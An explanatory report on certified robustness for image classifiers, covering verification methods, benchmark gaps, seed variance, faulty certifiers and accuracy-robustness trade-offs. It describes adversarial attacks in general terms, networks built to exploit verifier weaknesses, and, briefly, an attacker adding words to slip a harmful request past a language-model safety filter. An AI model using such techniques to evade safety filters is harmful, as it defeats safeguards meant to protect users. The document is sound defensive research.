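# Certified accuracy versus clean accuracy: can the gap close without fundamental changes to machine learning?

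## What do clean accuracy and certified accuracy measure, and what would closing the gap mean?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which perform many simple arithmetic steps using numbers learned from labelled examples. Their quality is usually measured by clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test images they label correctly. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the label is correct and a mathematical proof shows that no small change to the image, up to a stated size, would alter that label. Researchers have raised certified accuracy a good deal over the past decade, but it remains well below the clean accuracy of ordinary networks. Whether the gap can close without a fundamental change to machine learning depends partly on what "close" and "fundamental" mean.

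Certified accuracy, the stricter measure, exists because of adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. In a standard example, reproduced in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023), faint noise added to a photograph of a panda changes the network's label to "gibbon", though a person still sees a panda. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on one family of certified networks, points out that such changes are easy to compute but rarely occur by chance. Testing a network on randomly noisy pictures therefore reveals little about its worst case.

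### Four accuracies

Robustness depends on how we measure the size of a change to an image and on a radius $\varepsilon$, the largest change we consider. A classifier $F$ is robust at an image $x$ if $F(x') = F(x)$ for every $x'$ within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. Its robust accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly and at which it is robust.

Suppose a classifier labels nine of ten test images correctly, so its clean accuracy is 90%. One of the nine gets a different label when it is altered in some way within the radius, so robust accuracy is 80%. A proof method then verifies that seven of the remaining eight are robust, but fails on the last because its estimates are too crude or it runs out of time. Certified accuracy is therefore 70%.

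Robust accuracy is usually too hard to compute exactly, so researchers also attack the classifier and count the images that survive. This gives empirical robust accuracy, the share still labelled correctly after the strongest attacks tried. If the attacks find the one vulnerable image among the nine, the figure is 80%. If they miss it, the figure is 90%. Hence the ordering:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy ≤ clean accuracy.

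Proofs and attacks thus approach the same unknown number from opposite sides, as Li, Xie and Li (2020) describe in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness. A better attack can lower an empirical figure but not a certified one, because a sound proof already covers attacks that nobody has invented. Brau and colleagues recount how often stronger or merely better-tuned attacks weakened defences that had withstood the attacks known when they were proposed.

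Mangal and colleagues prove that a classifier's expected accuracy on future images cannot fall below its expected certified accuracy, whatever changes an attacker makes within the radius. They assume that images of different classes lie at least $2\varepsilon$ apart and that the true label stays constant within $\varepsilon$ of each natural image. Without some such assumption, the theorem would make no sense, because an attack could turn a cat into a dog and so change the correct label. Estimating certified accuracy from a finite test set adds sampling error. With 10,000 images, Hoeffding's inequality bounds that error at about 1.4 percentage points either way, with 95% confidence.

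### What the radius means in pixels

A digital image stores each pixel's colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Researchers usually rescale these to between 0 and 1, so neighbouring levels differ by 1/255. They then measure the size of a change to an image with a norm, and most work uses one of two norms.

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lets an attacker change every value in the picture at once, each by up to 8 of the 255 levels. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an ℓ2 radius limits the combined change across the whole picture. At an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, about 0.14, an attacker can change one value by 36 levels, 36 values by 6 levels each, or 1,296 values by one level each.

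These are very different tests, so a certified accuracy is close to meaningless without its norm and radius. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). Shifting every value by 8 levels produces a change of ℓ2 length 1.74, about twelve times the ℓ2 radius just given. An ℓ2 certificate at 36/255 covers a uniform shift of every value only up to about two thirds of one level.

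### Three ways to prove that a label is stable

A certificate is a computed radius within which the predicted label provably cannot change. Three families of method supply nearly all of them.

Bound propagation starts with the whole set of images within the radius and computes, layer by layer, ranges or simple shapes that are certain to contain every value the network could produce. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is higher than the highest possible score of each rival, no image in the set can change the label. The version that needs the least computation, interval bound propagation (IBP), keeps one lower and one upper limit for each value and takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once. The computed region always contains the true one but is usually larger, so these methods can fail to certify an image even when nothing within the radius would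 change its label.

Lipschitz methods limit how fast the network's scores can change. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. The margin is the difference between the highest class score and the second highest. When the margin is large and the constant is small, an image must change substantially before the network can predict a different class. For the ℓ2 norm, Brau and colleagues give the certified radius as the margin divided by $\sqrt{2}$ times the constant, so a margin of 0.4 and a constant of 1 yield about 0.28. The check takes one run of the network if its designers built it to have a small, known constant.

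Randomized smoothing classifies an image by vote. It makes many copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common label. A small change to the original image barely shifts the distribution of noisy copies, so a lopsided vote proves that the label stays the same for any change within a certain radius. The method works with any network, including a very large one. The proof applies to the voting procedure rather than to the network alone, and it holds only with a stated confidence, usually at least 99.9%, because a finite sample of copies can only estimate the vote.

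### Why exact proof is hard

All three families can fail to certify an image on which the classifier is in fact robust. Specialists call such methods incomplete, because a failed check may mean either a real weakness or a loose bound. Given unlimited time, a complete verifier either proves robustness or finds an altered image that changes the label. In the ten-image example, it would raise certified accuracy from 70% to the true robust accuracy of 80%.

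*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a complete verifier and explained why no such verifier should be expected to be fast on every network. It studied networks made of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass a positive number through unchanged and turn a negative number into zero. Once each unit is fixed as active or inactive, the network is a linear function and easy to check. But $n$ units have up to $2^n$ combinations of states. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks used to test Reluplex had 300 ReLUs each, and $2^{300}$ is around $10^{90}$. Reluplex could handle these networks because it could leave most units undecided during the search.

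A huge number of cases does not by itself prove that a problem is hard, since a cleverer method might skip nearly all of them. The actual argument translates a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. Write true as 1 and false as 0. A single ReLU then computes a clause with entries $q_1, q_2, q_3$:

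$$y = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3)).$$

The result is 1 if at least one entry is true and 0 otherwise. The results for all clauses add up to the number of clauses exactly when the assignment satisfies the whole formula. A program that could always decide quickly whether a network can reach a given output would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and with it every problem in the class called NP. The network question also belongs to NP, which makes it NP-complete. No one knows a fast general method for any NP-complete problem, and most experts think none exists.

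The original proof had flaws. Network inputs are continuous, so the construction has to force each one close to 0 or 1, but the component that Katz and colleagues added for this purpose also accepts one half. If every input is one half, each clause adds up to 1.5, which counts as satisfied, whatever the formula. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired this component and a gap in the argument that the problem lies in NP. The result still holds, and in a stronger form, because they showed hardness even for networks with just one layer. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), their later version, notes that an extended article by Katz and colleagues left a flaw uncorrected, so the repaired proof is the one to rely on.

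Approximating the answer is also hard. Li and colleagues report that, unless every NP problem has a fast solution, no fast verifier can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the true robust radius on all networks. These are worst-case results, though. The same survey found that the best complete verifiers could handle about 100,000 units within minutes if training had favoured easy verification, and about 10,000 units in roughly six layers if it had not. To close the gap, researchers need only one accurate, robust network that is easy to verify and a training method that finds it, and NP-completeness does not rule this out.

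### Three meanings of "closing the gap"

A model's certified accuracy can never exceed its clean accuracy, because an image counts towards certified accuracy only if the model labels it correctly. The two are equal at radius zero, and certified accuracy stays the same or falls as the radius grows. At best, then, the two remain equal, but a useless model can easily achieve that too.

A classifier that labels every image "cat" has no gap between clean and certified accuracy. Its label never changes, so it is robust on every image at any radius, but on a test set with ten equally common classes, both accuracies are 10%. Less extreme cases are more misleading. If one model scores 90% clean and 70% certified, and another scores 60% and 55%, the second has the smaller gap, 5 points against 20, but is less accurate on both measures.

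The difference within one model, then, can shrink merely because clean accuracy falls. It is useful for diagnosis and poor as a goal.

A better measure is the distance from a model's certified accuracy to the clean accuracy of the best unconstrained model, one trained without regard to certification. If that model scores 95%, the two models above fall short by 25 and 40 points, so the one with the higher certified accuracy ranks first. Mangal and colleagues track progress this way, comparing the best reported clean accuracy with the best reported certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255.

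A tiny radius can make even this difference vanish. If the radius is so large that the permitted changes turn one object into another, neither people nor machines can succeed. The demanding version of the question therefore fixes a radius at which people still label the altered images correctly. It then asks for a certified model whose clean accuracy is close to the best available and whose certified accuracy at that radius is only slightly lower. Closing the gap in this sense would matter to someone choosing between a certified network and an ordinary one.

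### What a certificate leaves open

Even if the gap closed in the demanding sense, users would have less than the word "certified" suggests. A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, but a classifier can be confidently wrong and still perfectly stable. Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions on a test set, where the true labels are known, but nobody has those labels in use. A certificate also doesn't cover changes that are larger than its radius or of another kind. For example, a slight rotation doesn't change the meaning of a stop sign, but it changes most of the image's pixel values by a large amount. Physical attacks with printed patches or patterned eyeglasses also fall outside the usual norms.

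Cullen and colleagues (2025) draw on limits like these in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* to argue that certification is not ready for widespread use as a way of securing AI systems and risks becoming security theatre. One of their theorems is that a certificate does not show whether someone has already altered the image. Another concerns an attacker who works in a different norm from the certificate.

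The point about altered inputs is correct, but how much it matters depends on how the certificate is used. Suppose a panda image lies 0.05 from the boundary with "gibbon", and an attacker moves it 0.25 straight across. It now lies 0.20 inside the gibbon region, where a sound certificate can give a radius of up to 0.20 for the wrong label. Anyone who treats any certificate as a sign of safety will be fooled. Mangal and colleagues describe a stricter rule, under which the user accepts a prediction only if the certified radius is at least as large as the attacker's budget. With a budget of 0.25, the altered panda must fail this check, because the original image lies within 0.25 of it and has a different label. The user still cannot tell whether an image has been altered, but whenever the check passes, the label is the same one the original would have received.

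The rule requires someone to know the attacker's budget and norm, and an attacker can deliberately push images into failing the check so that the system refuses to answer. The pixel arithmetic above supports Cullen and colleagues on the mismatch of norms. Mangal and colleagues respond that robustness to small norm-bounded changes is a minimum requirement, and that some other changes, such as rotation, can be certified by bounding the angle instead of the pixels. Their response is a reasonable defence of the research, but it only weakly supports any claim that a certified system is secure.

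The software that issues certificates can also be wrong. Brau and colleagues describe a formal audit that found exploitable errors in one widely used method. In one demonstration, the program certified a model as robust on 98.42% of the images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, although some of those images had adversarial examples within the radius.

### How fundamental is fundamental?

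Almost any proposal to narrow the gap changes something. Four kinds of change are worth keeping apart:

1. More data and compute: the same training method and network design, with more images, larger models or longer runs.
2. A new loss or architecture: a different quantity for training to minimise, or a network built from different parts, with learning still a matter of adjusting weights to reduce an average loss over examples.
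3. A new learning principle: some other account of what a system should extract from examples, or of how it should do so.
4. A weaker or different guarantee: proofs that hold only with high probability, that cover other kinds of change, or that let the classifier decline to answer.

The first three are ordered from least to most fundamental. The fourth falls outside that order because it changes the goal and may leave the learning method unchanged. A method can fit more than one category. Training a network to lower a provable bound on its worst-case loss changes the loss, so much of the existing work on certification already goes beyond scale alone. Randomized smoothing can use an ordinary network almost unchanged, but its guarantee holds only with high probability.

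## How large is the gap today, and what is it made of?

On CIFAR-10, the best network with a deterministic guarantee has a clean accuracy of 92.7% and a certified accuracy of 81.7% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the figures are 57.0% and 41.2%. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports both results, using networks whose design keeps the Lipschitz constant at or below 1.

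*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) takes the best published accuracies of ordinary networks from public leaderboards: 99.5% on CIFAR-10, 96.1% on CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes) and 91.0% on ImageNet. Certified accuracy at 36/255 is 17.8 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 49.8 points lower on ImageNet.

### The best current scores

The ℓ∞ results below come from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026). Its method, AD-CERT, trains a network to lower a provable bound while imitating a second, adversarially trained network. The paper also lists earlier methods' scores, including those of SortNet, a Lipschitz design for the ℓ∞ norm. The last column gives the gap between certified accuracy and the best ordinary accuracy on Bunzel's list, which doesn't cover MNIST or Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

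| Dataset | Norm and radius | Network | Basis of the guarantee | Clean (%) | Certified (%) | Shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | LipNeXt, generated data | Lipschitz bound | 92.7 | 81.7 | 17.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 72/255 | LipNeXt, generated data | Lipschitz bound | 92.7 | 68.6 | 30.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 108/255 | LipNeXt, generated data | Lipschitz bound | 92.7 | 55.8 | 43.7 |
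| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 36/255 | LipNeXt, generated data | Lipschitz bound | 63.6 | 55.2 | 40.9 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | LipNeXt | Lipschitz bound | 45.5 | 35.0 | – |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | LipNeXt | Lipschitz bound | 57.0 | 41.2 | 49.8 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | LipNeXt, separate model | Lipschitz bound | 41.0 | 22.4 | 68.6 |
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.1 | AD-CERT | Bounds plus search | 99.3 | 98.5 | – |
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.3 | AD-CERT | Bounds plus search | 98.9 | 94.0 | – |
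| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | AD-CERT | Bounds plus search | 79.2 | 65.1 | 34.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | SortNet | Lipschitz bound | 54.8 | 40.4 | 59.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | AD-CERT | Bounds plus search | 53.7 | 35.8 | 63.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ℓ∞, 1/255 | AD-CERT | Bounds plus search | 40.1 | 28.2 | – |

The table includes only deterministic guarantees, so it leaves out randomized smoothing, which researchers often test at larger ℓ2 radii such as 1. The ImageNet rows therefore show what Lipschitz networks have achieved so far, not an upper limit for certification in general.

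All three ℓ2 rows for CIFAR-10 come from one network, so clean accuracy stays the same while certified accuracy drops by 25.9 points as the radius triples. The two ImageNet rows come from different networks. Hu and colleagues trained each for changes up to 1.5 times the radius at which they tested it, and training for the larger radius lowered clean accuracy by 16 points.

On MNIST the gap has almost closed. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, which lets an attacker shift every pixel by about 25 of the 255 levels, AD-CERT certifies 98.5% of the test images. The adversarially trained network it imitates has a clean accuracy of 99.5%. Certification and high accuracy can therefore coexist, at least on centred handwritten digits with a plain background.

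Some rows would change under another definition of "best". On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CC-DIST has a clean accuracy of 81.6%, 2.3 points above AD-CERT, and a certified accuracy of 64.6%, half a point below it. Someone who expects few attacks might prefer CC-DIST. The results also depend on the training data. Hu and colleagues added images from a diffusion model for the CIFAR rows, and with the original training images alone their best network reached 85.0% clean and 73.2% certified accuracy at 36/255.

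### Lost, broken and unproved predictions

A shortfall of 34 points can arise in several ways. The certified network may get ordinary images wrong that another network gets right. It may label an image correctly and then change its answer under attack. Or its answer may withstand every attack tried while the verifier fails to prove that it always will. For a chosen ordinary network, these parts add up to the whole distance:

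$$
A_{\text{ordinary}} - A_{\text{certified}} = (A_{\text{ordinary}} - A_{\text{clean}}) + (A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{empirical}}) + (A_{\text{empirical}} - A_{\text{certified}}).
$$

Here $A_{\text{ordinary}}$ is the clean accuracy of the ordinary network, and the other three accuracies belong to the certified one. The differences on the right are lost clean accuracy, broken predictions and unproved predictions. Lost clean accuracy is a net figure because the two networks misclassify different images.

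The formula requires clean, empirical robust and certified accuracy for the same network at the same radius, and Melis and colleagues publish all three. They attacked each image with AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks. If no attack changed the label, they tried to prove it stable with α,β-CROWN, a verifier that computes quick bounds and then searches exhaustively where the bounds are too loose. They allowed up to 1,000 seconds per image.

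For the ordinary network, we use a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image classifier. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) reports training one to a clean accuracy of 92.95% on CIFAR-10. Under attack at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, it labelled only 0.28% of the test images correctly. The AD-CERT network has a different, seven-layer design, so some of the difference in clean accuracy may come from the design rather than the training.

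At an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, the AD-CERT network has 79.21% clean accuracy, 68.39% accuracy after attack and 65.08% certified accuracy. The table below breaks down its shortfall and that of the version trained for 8/255. It also includes their teachers, the two adversarially trained networks they imitate. All figures are in percentage points.

| Network on CIFAR-10 | Lost clean accuracy | Broken predictions | Unproved predictions | Total |
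|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT, 2/255 | 13.74 | 10.82 | 3.31 | 27.87 |
| AD-CERT, 8/255 | 39.26 | 17.00 | 0.85 | 57.11 |
| Teacher, 2/255 | 4.28 | 16.26 | about 72 | about 93 |
| Teacher, 8/255 | 19.40 | 31.56 | about 42 | about 93 |

Unproved predictions are the smallest part of the shortfall in both AD-CERT networks. No verifier can certify a prediction that an attack has changed, so even a perfect verifier could raise these networks' certified accuracy by at most 3.31 points at 2/255 and 0.85 points at 8/255, leaving nearly all of the shortfall in place.

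For the teachers, unproved predictions are by far the largest part of the gap. Under attack, 72.41% of the 2/255 teacher's labels remain correct, more than for the AD-CERT network, but the verifier can prove almost none of them. Certified training removed most of the unproved part but roughly tripled the loss of clean accuracy. A better verifier could therefore matter a great deal if it could prove the predictions of networks like the teachers without certified training.

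The certified accuracy of the teachers is only a rough estimate. Melis and colleagues give it as approximately zero because the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within the time limit. Even a verifier that could certify a quarter of all images would fail on ten in a row about 6% of the time. A full test of 10,000 images at 1,000 seconds each would take about 116 days. Verifying the AD-CERT network at 2/255 took three days on part of a data-centre graphics card.

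Certified training methods can also differ in how much accuracy they lose to attacks and how much they lose because the verifier can't prove robustness. Melis and colleagues trained AD-CERT and CC-DIST with the same teacher and tested them with the same verifier. At 2/255, CC-DIST had higher accuracy under attack, 69.97% against 68.38%, but it left about 10 points unproved, compared with about 3 for AD-CERT. The attack results suggest that CC-DIST may be slightly more robust, even though its certified accuracy is clearly lower.

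The difference is larger between the best models of each kind. The most robust adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model on Bunzel's list correctly labels 75.28% of test images after attack at 8/255, while the best certified accuracy in the table above is 40.4%. For ℓ2, the best accuracy after attack is 87.28% at radius 0.5, while LipNeXt certifies 55.8% at the slightly smaller radius of 0.42. Stronger attacks could lower the two figures measured after attack, but unless they lower them substantially, some existing networks are already far more robust than any network with a proof.

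### Which ordinary network?

How much clean accuracy a robust model loses depends on which ordinary network it is compared with. Bunzel measured this effect on 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the 98 listed models average 87.5% clean accuracy. That is 12.0 points below the best ordinary model, but only 7.6 points below an ordinary network of the same or similar architecture. Much of the loss that appears to come from robustness therefore comes from using an older or weaker design.

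These models are adversarially trained and scored with AutoAttack rather than certificates. The 12.0 and 7.6 points therefore measure the accuracy lost to adversarial training. Certified training at the same radius reduces accuracy far more. SortNet's clean accuracy is 54.8%, nearly 45 points below that of the best ordinary model.

The same pattern holds in Bunzel's other comparisons. For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, the average loss is 7.7 points against the best ordinary model and 3.5 against a matched one. For CIFAR-100 at 8/255 in ℓ∞, the losses are 29.5 and 17.5 points, and for ImageNet at 4/255 they are 17.9 and 8.5.

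The matched figures are approximate. Bunzel found counterparts for 184 of the models, but in 94 cases he had to use a related architecture because nobody had published an ordinary accuracy for the same one. With exact matches only, the loss rises from 7.6 to 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ and falls from 17.5 to 14.0 on CIFAR-100. About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models also had extra training data. Their ordinary counterparts might have scored higher with the same data, so the matched comparison may understate the loss.

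The average also understates progress. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models fall 5.9 points short of the best ordinary model on clean accuracy, about half the average shortfall for all 98 models.

The same check on LipNeXt gives very different results for the two datasets. Its 92.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is level with the ordinary ResNet-18, 3.3 points below a WideResNet-28-10 (a larger network that scores 96.0%) and 6.8 points below the best model, so the loss ranges from almost none to moderate depending on the comparison. On ImageNet, its 57.0% is 34 points below the best ordinary model and about 26 below the median one on the leaderboard, so no reasonable choice of ordinary network makes the loss small.

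### Does a different random seed change the answer?

Training starts from random weights and goes through the examples in random order. A number called the seed determines both, so two runs that differ only in their seed produce different networks. If certified accuracy varied widely between such runs, scores from single runs would be unreliable.

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, tested this with ten small residual networks on each of two datasets, MNIST and a set of Mars surface images from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the networks classify by whether they show frost. They stopped training each network when it reached 99.4% test accuracy on MNIST or 84% on the Mars images, then ran α,β-CROWN on the same 100 test images for every network, with a limit of five minutes per image.

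The MNIST networks had nearly identical accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.007, slightly under two of the 255 pixel levels, the verifier certified 54.3% of images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. The best and worst seeds differed by 83 points. On the Mars images, the standard deviation reached 11.8 points.

Le and Cao compared these spreads with the gains claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness, including *LipNeXt*. The largest gain in each paper ranged from 2.0 to 9.85 points, and they found no confidence intervals in any of the papers. The largest spread on each dataset exceeds all 11 gains. They concluded that such gains are unconvincing without a measure of uncertainty.

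The MNIST result is statistically strong, but the Mars result is weaker than its headline figure of 11.8 points suggests, since that is the maximum over six radii. At the other five, the standard deviation is between 4.9 and 6.3 points, which is smaller than five of the 11 gains. Even at the maximum, a significance test could not distinguish the spread from a gain of 9.85 points.

A bigger difficulty is that Le and Cao trained their networks in the ordinary way, while the surveyed papers improve networks built or trained for robustness. For the ordinary MNIST networks, average certified accuracy drops from 81.6% at a radius of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008. When accuracy falls this steeply, a small difference in robustness between two networks produces a large difference in the share of images certified at a given radius. The AD-CERT network on MNIST still certifies 98.5% of images at a radius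 of 0.1, more than twelve times 0.008.

Networks trained for certification vary much less. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Melis and colleagues ran each of three methods with three seeds and found standard deviations in certified accuracy of 0.15, 0.32 and 0.90 points. Chiron and colleagues ran their own Lipschitz training method three times and found standard deviations of 0.14 points at one setting and 1.76 at another. Three runs are too few for a precise estimate, but a spread of a point or two cannot account for a shortfall of 18 to 69 points.

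Variation between random seeds can account for differences between rival methods. In the main comparison by Melis and colleagues, AD-CERT leads CC-DIST by 0.32 points at 8/255, which equals the standard deviation of CC-DIST. The lead is a more convincing 1.1 points when averaged over three seeds in a common setup. Le and Cao are right that researchers should report several seeds, although the problem is smaller for certified training than their numbers indicate.

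Choosing the best-scoring seed may not help either. Le and Cao split their 100 images into two halves and checked whether the networks with the most certified images in one half also had the most in the other. The correlation was at least 0.97 on MNIST but fell as low as 0.31 on the Mars images. With only 50 images in each half, chance alone can move a certified share by about 7 points, roughly as much as changing the seed did at most radii. The weak correlation may therefore be due as much to the small test as to the networks.

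### When the certifier is wrong

Certifiers can issue false certificates, as in the MNIST case above, and rounding is a common cause. The proofs treat a network as a function of exact real numbers, but computers keep only a limited number of digits. In the usual 32-bit format, for example, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. A network performs millions of such operations, and if its margin is barely large enough for a certificate, the accumulated error can make the certificate false.

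Le and Cao recount several cases of verification tools giving wrong or inconsistent results. Jia and Rinard developed a way to find counterexamples to false robustness claims, and showed how to construct networks that exploit a verifier's weaknesses. Manino and colleagues built a benchmark aimed at rounding errors, and 3% of the tools' verdicts on it were wrong. In the 2025 edition of the main verification competition, the same check sometimes gave different results on different hardware.

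The 3% comes from tests meant to provoke errors, so it is a poor guide to how often certificates fail in ordinary use. Every false certificate raises the reported certified accuracy, so removing false certificates would widen the gap. One safeguard that takes little compute is to attack the images a program has certified, since a single successful attack exposes a fault. A stronger safeguard is a certifier whose code has a machine-checked proof of correctness, though the proof must cover the arithmetic the computer actually performs.

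### Patches, text and language models

All the figures so far concern small changes spread over a whole image. An attacker with a printed sticker can instead change a few pixels by any amount. Certified defences against such patches guarantee that no patch up to a stated size can change the predicted label, whatever it shows and wherever it is placed.

Many certified defenses against adversarial patches use masking. The defender prepares a set of masks so that, wherever a patch lies, at least one mask covers it completely. The defender then checks whether the classifier labels a clean image correctly under every pair of masks. If it does, an attacker who adds a patch to that image cannot stop the defender from recovering the correct label. A mask that covers the patch leaves the same image as it would if applied to the clean one, so the label stays correct whichever second mask the defender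 adds.

This argument assumes a clean image, but a deployed system cannot know whether its input is clean. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that the usual check always fails on an image with a successful patch. Masking the patch restores the original label, but the unmasked image gets the attacker's label, so the labels disagree and the system issues no certificate. The paper's method applies up to four masks at once to tell clean images from patched ones. It can then recover and certify a patched image's original label, assuming the image contains at most one patch.

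On ImageNet with a patch size of 16 pixels, Zhou and colleagues report an accuracy of 35.1% for such certificates on patched images, while the leading earlier method scores zero. Masking also avoids most of the loss in clean accuracy that smoothing-based patch defences incur. But 35.1% is about 56 points below the best ordinary ImageNet accuracy, so under this demanding test the gap is at least as large as it is for small changes to every pixel.

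Text needs a different measure of a change's size, because a word cannot change by 1/255. A certificate might cover every way of replacing up to a given number of words with listed synonyms. For a sentence of 20 words with ten synonyms each, replacing up to two words gives 19,201 versions including the original, few enough for a program to check them all. The gap then consists only of lost and broken predictions, with no unproved ones. Replacing exactly five words gives about 1.55 billion versions, so the defender needs bounds or sampling again.

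Accuracy is harder to define for language models because most replies have no single correct label. A certificate has to concern a yes-or-no property, such as whether a safety filter still flags a harmful request after an attacker adds up to 20 words to it. A filter that flags every request would get a perfect certified score, so the score means little unless it is reported with the share of harmless requests that the filter lets through.

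## Does the data rule out a classifier that is both accurate and robust?

In the two AD-CERT networks, nearly all of the shortfall is lost clean accuracy and broken predictions, which a better verifier cannot recover. The data may be the cause. If images of different classes are too alike, no classifier can be both accurate and robust, and even a fundamental change to machine learning would not close the gap.

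### One strong feature and many weak ones

The best-known argument for such a trade-off comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They constructed an artificial task in which they could prove that accuracy and robustness conflict. Each input has a label $y$, which is $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability, one strong feature $x_1$ and $d$ weak features:

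$$
x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases}
\qquad
x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1).
$$

If $p = 0.95$, the strong feature matches the label 95% of the time. Each weak feature is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean shifted slightly, by $\eta$, towards the label. With $\eta = 0.03$, a single weak feature has the right sign only about 51% of the time. But the average of 10,000 of them has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. A classifier that uses only the sign of this average is right 99.87% of the time.

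An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can turn each weak feature's lean of 0.03 towards the label into a lean of 0.03 away from it. The same classifier is then right 0.13% of the time. The strong feature is always 1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't flip its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack.

Combining the two kinds of feature doesn't make a classifier both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$ whenever the attacker's radius is at least $2\eta$. With $p = 0.95$ this bound is $19\delta$, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

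Counting 100 typical inputs shows where this comes from. In five of them, the strong feature is wrong. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes at most one mistake in the hundred, so it must follow the weak features in at least four of those five. The attacker then flips the weak features of the 95 inputs whose strong feature is right. These altered inputs are statistically identical to natural inputs whose strong feature is wrong, so the classifier again follows the weak features at least four times in five and gets at most 19 of the 95 right. The other five inputs, whose features now all point to the wrong label, cannot raise this limit, so robust accuracy is at most 19%. At 96% clean accuracy, the same count gives a limit of 76%.

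The theorem covers every classifier, including one that knows the distribution perfectly, so more training data would not help. But in this task, giving up only about five points of clean accuracy raises robust accuracy from almost nothing to 95%. This effect alone could explain the 40.4% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 only if robust features were enough to identify the class of about four photographs in ten.

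Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in MNIST, using simple linear classifiers. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that correlate only weakly with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. Adding weaker pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness. So real images do contain such weak features, but the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy a classifier must lose without them.

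### Errors near the boundary

A classifier can fail under attack in two ways, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separate. Natural error is the share of inputs that it gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of its decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. Together they make up the robust error:

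$$
\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}.
$$

This equation holds for every classifier and every distribution, because an attack can change a correct prediction only if the decision boundary is within the allowed perturbation distance of the input. The AD-CERT network for 2/255 has a natural error of 20.8%. Its boundary error is between 10.8% and 14.1%, since the verifier leaves 3.3% of the images undecided.

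The equation allows both errors to be zero, so it does not imply a trade-off. Zhang and colleagues show that they can conflict by dividing a line into stripes with alternating labels, each as wide as the attacker's radius. With a radius of 0.1, the line from 0 to 1 has ten stripes. A classifier that reproduces the stripes exactly has no natural error, but every point lies within 0.1 of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong on half the line and has no boundary, so its robust error is 50%.

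The example works because the attacker can move a point into a stripe where the true label is different, so the classifier shouldn't have to keep the same label there. Zhang and colleagues used the same decomposition to design TRADES, a form of adversarial training that adds a penalty whenever a prediction changes within the radius. The weight on the penalty controls how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness. People need such a weight in practice, but that doesn't prove that the true labels of photographs also change within the radius.

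### How far apart are photographs of different classes?

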